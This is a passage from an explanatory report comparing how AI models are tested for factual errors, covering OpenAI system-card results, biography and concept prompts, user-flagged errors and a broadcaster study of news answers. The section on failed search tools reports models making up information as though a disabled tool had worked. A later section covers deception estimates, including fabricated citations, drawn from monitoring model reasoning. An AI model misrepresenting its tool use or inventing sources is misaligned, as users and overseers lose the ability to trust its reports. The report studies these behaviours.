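A model that hallucinates can also get a perfect score on MASK. If a model wrongly believes that Karpathy wrote a famous paper on image recognition and repeats this under every kind of pressure, it is honest by MASK's definition but wrong every time. The lower score for Mythos 5.1 is therefore not evidence that it invents more facts, and a high score would not be a reason to trust its references.

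The three kinds of risky question don't help predict errors like these. The moon landing is a very familiar subject, and Claude would almost certainly describe it correctly under an ordinary prompt. Users of Anthropic's own apps are unlikely to encounter a system prompt that promotes a hoax, but other companies build products on the same models and write their own instructions, which users usually can't see.

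## ChatGPT and other consumer assistants with web search

A consumer app may behave differently from the model that researchers study because it has hidden instructions and web search, and because its users rarely ask the kinds of questions used in the research, such as which district an Indian transport-office code belongs to. The closest public evidence on ordinary use comes from OpenAI, which can test its models on real conversations, and from broadcasters that put news questions to several assistants.

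### Prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a test of four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. Two of the models, gpt-5-thinking and the older o3, reason before they answer, while gpt-5-main and the older GPT-4o respond faster. A grader model with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them for minor and major errors.

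The table combines results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* with the same models' SimpleQA results. The numbers of wrong claims per answer are estimated from the other columns.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Wrong on SimpleQA, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
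| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 | 52% |

OpenAI gives "hallucination rate" yet another meaning, the share of claims that are wrong. For gpt-5-thinking, that rate works out to about one wrong claim for every three answers, so up to a third of its answers could have contained an error. The true share of answers with errors would be lower if some answers contained several. The 4.8% counts only answers with a major error.

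Some of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made about 38% fewer wrong claims per answer, but also 13% fewer correct ones. Among the reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims than o3 and only 6% fewer correct ones.

SimpleQA scores would have predicted these results poorly. gpt-5-thinking gave only 13% fewer wrong answers than o3 on SimpleQA, but its share of wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts was 65% lower. o3 did slightly better than gpt-5-main on SimpleQA but clearly worse on ChatGPT prompts. The models could search the web for the ChatGPT prompts but not for SimpleQA, so the change in ranking may come from search, from the questions or from both.

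People who checked the claims independently agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the people had missed. In a typical sample of claims, such errors could not explain all of the 25% disagreement, because the grader marked no more than 13% of any model's claims wrong. Either the checked sample contained unusually many errors, or people also rejected many claims that the grader accepted, in which case the true error rates could be well above those in the table. Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because the same grader marked all four.

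Users did not always know which of these models was answering. In the GPT-5 version of ChatGPT, a router sent each message to the fast model or the reasoning model, depending partly on how complex the message seemed, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Two people asking much the same question could therefore get answers from different models, one with twice the share of wrong claims. Adding "think hard about this" to a message could make the router choose the reasoning model.

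### Biographies and concepts, with and without search

OpenAI also tested its models on two public sets of prompts, which come closer to separating kinds of question. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular objects, such as a person or a place. FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. This time o3 graded the answers by listing the claims in each one, then using a browser to check them in batches of ten. Its own answers scored among the worst, so the grading doesn't seem to have been biased in its favour.

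The table shows the share of wrong claims for five reasoning models, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Concepts, no search | Concepts, search | Objects, no search | Objects, search | Biographies, no search | Biographies, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
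| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Biographies had the highest error rate for every model OpenAI tested, with or without search, though it tested gpt-5-main and GPT-4o only without search. This is the clearest case so far of a ranking of question types that holds both across models and when a search tool is added. Biographies probably cause more errors because they are full of dates, places and job titles that a model can't work out from anything else.

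Search nearly closed the gap between biographies and concepts, though. The share of claims that o3 got wrong was about four times as high in biographies as in answers about concepts without search, but only 1.3 times as high with it. Most of the errors that search removed were about people, which makes sense if search mainly supplies facts that the model failed to recall. Errors about concepts fell much less, and for o4-mini they rose slightly. A user who relied on the results without search would still be right to worry most about biographies, but would greatly overestimate how much riskier they were with search.

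A request for a biography is also easier to answer accurately than a familiar-name question, because the model can leave out a birthday it isn't sure of. When asked directly for the birthday, it has to answer or abstain. This may be why gpt-5-thinking, without search, was wrong on 40% of SimpleQA questions but on only 3.7% of its claims in biographies. OpenAI does not sort the people in the biographies by how well known they are, so the results don't show whether error rates differ between famous and obscure people.

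With search available, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong on prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, but no more than 1% on any of the public sets. The graders differed, which could explain part of the gap, but the lower figure is still not a safe estimate of the product's error rate.

### When the search tool fails

An assistant's search tool can fail. To imitate this, OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing, then disabled the tool or made it return errors. It counted an answer as deceptive if the model misrepresented what it had done, for instance by making up information as though the tool had worked. The rate of deceptive answers was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December, reports a rate of 9% for both GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

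Newer models still differ widely in how often they acknowledge that a search tool is missing. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its apps use to discourage such behaviour, so ChatGPT users should have seen fewer failures.

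Whether a model admits that it lacks information can also depend on the answer format the user asks for. OpenAI asked models about charts after removing the images. When the format requirements were strict, such as outputting only an integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking still answered 89% of the time. With looser requirements, it answered 54% of the time. The older GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34% of the time in both conditions. The fame of the subject and the kind of fact were the same in both conditions, and search could not have helped.

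### Results by topic

The December 2025 tests also used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used a classifier to pick out five topics: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events and news. With search available, GPT-5.2 Thinking got fewer than 1% of claims wrong on each topic.

That figure is less than a quarter of the 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking four months earlier, but the difference may overstate how much errors fell. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. The five topics may be easier than the rest of ChatGPT's traffic, or the company may have changed the prompts or the grader.

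OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, makes the improvement sound larger, reporting that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both descriptions can be true if errors were already rare. For example, a fall from ten faulty answers in a hundred to seven is a 30% reduction, but few users would notice it. The 30% figure also applies only to the maximum reasoning effort, which most everyday chats don't use.

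Academic essays are the topic nearest to citation requests, but many conversations about essays concern structure or style and involve no references. Elsewhere, OpenAI counts fabricated citations as one form of deception. It estimates that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real ChatGPT traffic and GPT-5.1 Thinking in 7.7%. These rates also include invented facts, false reports of what a tool returned, overconfidence and promises to keep working in the background, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for citations. The estimates come from monitoring the model's reasoning, which would probably miss a false reference if nothing in that reasoning indicated it was false.

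### Deliberately difficult prompts

Two OpenAI documents from 2026 report factuality tests that the company deliberately made hard. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, describes three sets of prompts, which OpenAI used again in August for an update to ChatGPT. The first set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second consists of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where a mistake could have serious consequences.

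OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents the August update, compares two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant. Factual error rates were roughly 60% lower with GPT-5.6 Sol on all three sets. With the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, they were more than 60% lower on the high-stakes questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

Sol and Luna show that two models released on the same day can affect the relative risk of question types differently, which matters more here than the size of either improvement. Suppose that GPT-5.5 Instant got 10% of claims wrong on high-stakes questions and 8% on fact-heavy conversations. Applying the real reductions to these invented rates, Sol's error rates would be 4% and 3.2%, so high-stakes questions would still be riskier. Luna's would be below 4% and about 5.6%, so fact-heavy conversations would be riskier.

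OpenAI warns that these error rates do not show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use, because it chose the prompts to expose hallucinations. A model could get a large share of those prompts wrong and still be right in nearly all everyday conversations. Likewise, a 60% improvement on difficult prompts need not mean a 60% improvement on easy ones, where there are fewer errors to fix.

### Errors that users had flagged

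The flagged conversations allow a more direct test of whether particular questions stay risky. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how often GPT-5.6 Sol made any factual error in these conversations and how often it repeated the exact error that a user had flagged. The model made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at the fastest settings, which use little reasoning.

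The July result shows why both counts are needed. If a model repeats far fewer old errors but makes only slightly fewer errors overall, it must be making different mistakes in many of the same conversations. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Counting only repeated errors would make that look like progress, although the model was just as likely to get the question wrong. A model that keeps giving the same wrong date is more likely to have learned it from a mistaken source.

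Flagged conversations also exaggerate how risky the questions were. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, only the users who received the wrong answer have an error to flag. When the company runs the same model on those flagged conversations again, it will be wrong only one time in five, so the error rate appears to fall from 100% to 20% even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI avoids the worst of this problem by testing the older model on the same conversations, so that both models get a fresh attempt.

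OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use, even for the new model. In effect, it predicts that questions earlier models got wrong will remain riskier than average. A fairer comparison would be with other fact-heavy conversations, because many ordinary chats, such as requests to rewrite an email, contain few facts to get wrong.

Users can also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks about their own village will spot an invented postmaster, and someone who looks up an invented article won't find it. A plausible but wrong detail about a celebrity is easier to miss. If questions about familiar names mostly produce errors of that sort, flagged conversations will underrepresent those errors.

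To estimate ordinary behaviour, OpenAI also simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. It sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, excluded those with images or audio, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. Because the sample was otherwise random, it should resemble everyday text chats much better than the difficult prompts do. The simulation predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the overall rate of fabricated facts very low, but says its detector for them is less precise than its others. It also tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real conversations. The estimated rates of different behaviours were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so the predicted 10% drop is only modest evidence of improvement.

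### News questions

All of this evidence comes from the company that makes the product. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published an outside test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

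The journalists also judged whether an answer gave enough context and kept opinion apart from fact, so unlike the earlier error rates, the 45% can include answers with no false statements. The 20% is closer to OpenAI's count of answers with a major error, and it nearly matches the 20.6% for GPT-4o. That may be a coincidence, because the broadcasters averaged four assistants and asked only about news. They also ran their test before GPT-5 came out, so neither of their figures describes current products.

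Some of the errors were about very familiar subjects. When asked who the Pope was, some assistants named Francis after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Francis had been the right answer when the models were trained, so the cause differs from that of a familiar-name error, although the two look alike. Search should fix such mistakes, provided that the assistant runs a search and uses the results over what it learned in training. The frequent problems with sources are consistent with the Tow Center's finding that search tools often credit news articles to the wrong publisher.

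### How testers choose risky questions

OpenAI and the broadcasters chose their questions by past failure, stakes or topic. None of these criteria matches the three kinds of question that research on a few models has singled out, and neither OpenAI nor the broadcasters report separate results for those kinds.

A question's stakes depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do, not on how likely a wrong answer is. The maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is a high-stakes fact that a model has probably seen thousands of times, while the birthplace of a minor botanist is easy to get wrong and seldom matters. Users have reason to check the dose because an error could be harmful, and the birthplace because an error is likely. Difficult medical, legal and financial questions are both high-stakes and easy to get wrong, so a lower error rate on a set of them doesn't show whether the model has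 become better at obscure subjects, at rare details of familiar ones, or at finding the right page.

Topics mix the three kinds of question, as the domains in AA-Omniscience do. The public prompts come closest to separating them, because they distinguish biographies from concepts, but they do not distinguish well-known people from little-known ones or include a category for references.

OpenAI could produce the missing results more easily than anyone else, since it already sorts real prompts with a classifier and checks the answers claim by claim. Citation requests would be easy to recognise from their wording. The other two kinds would be harder to tell apart because, as in SimpleQA, this requires judging how rare the detail is as well as how famous the subject is. OpenAI would also have to count abstentions separately, because a rate based on the claims in an answer leaves out every question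 the model declined.
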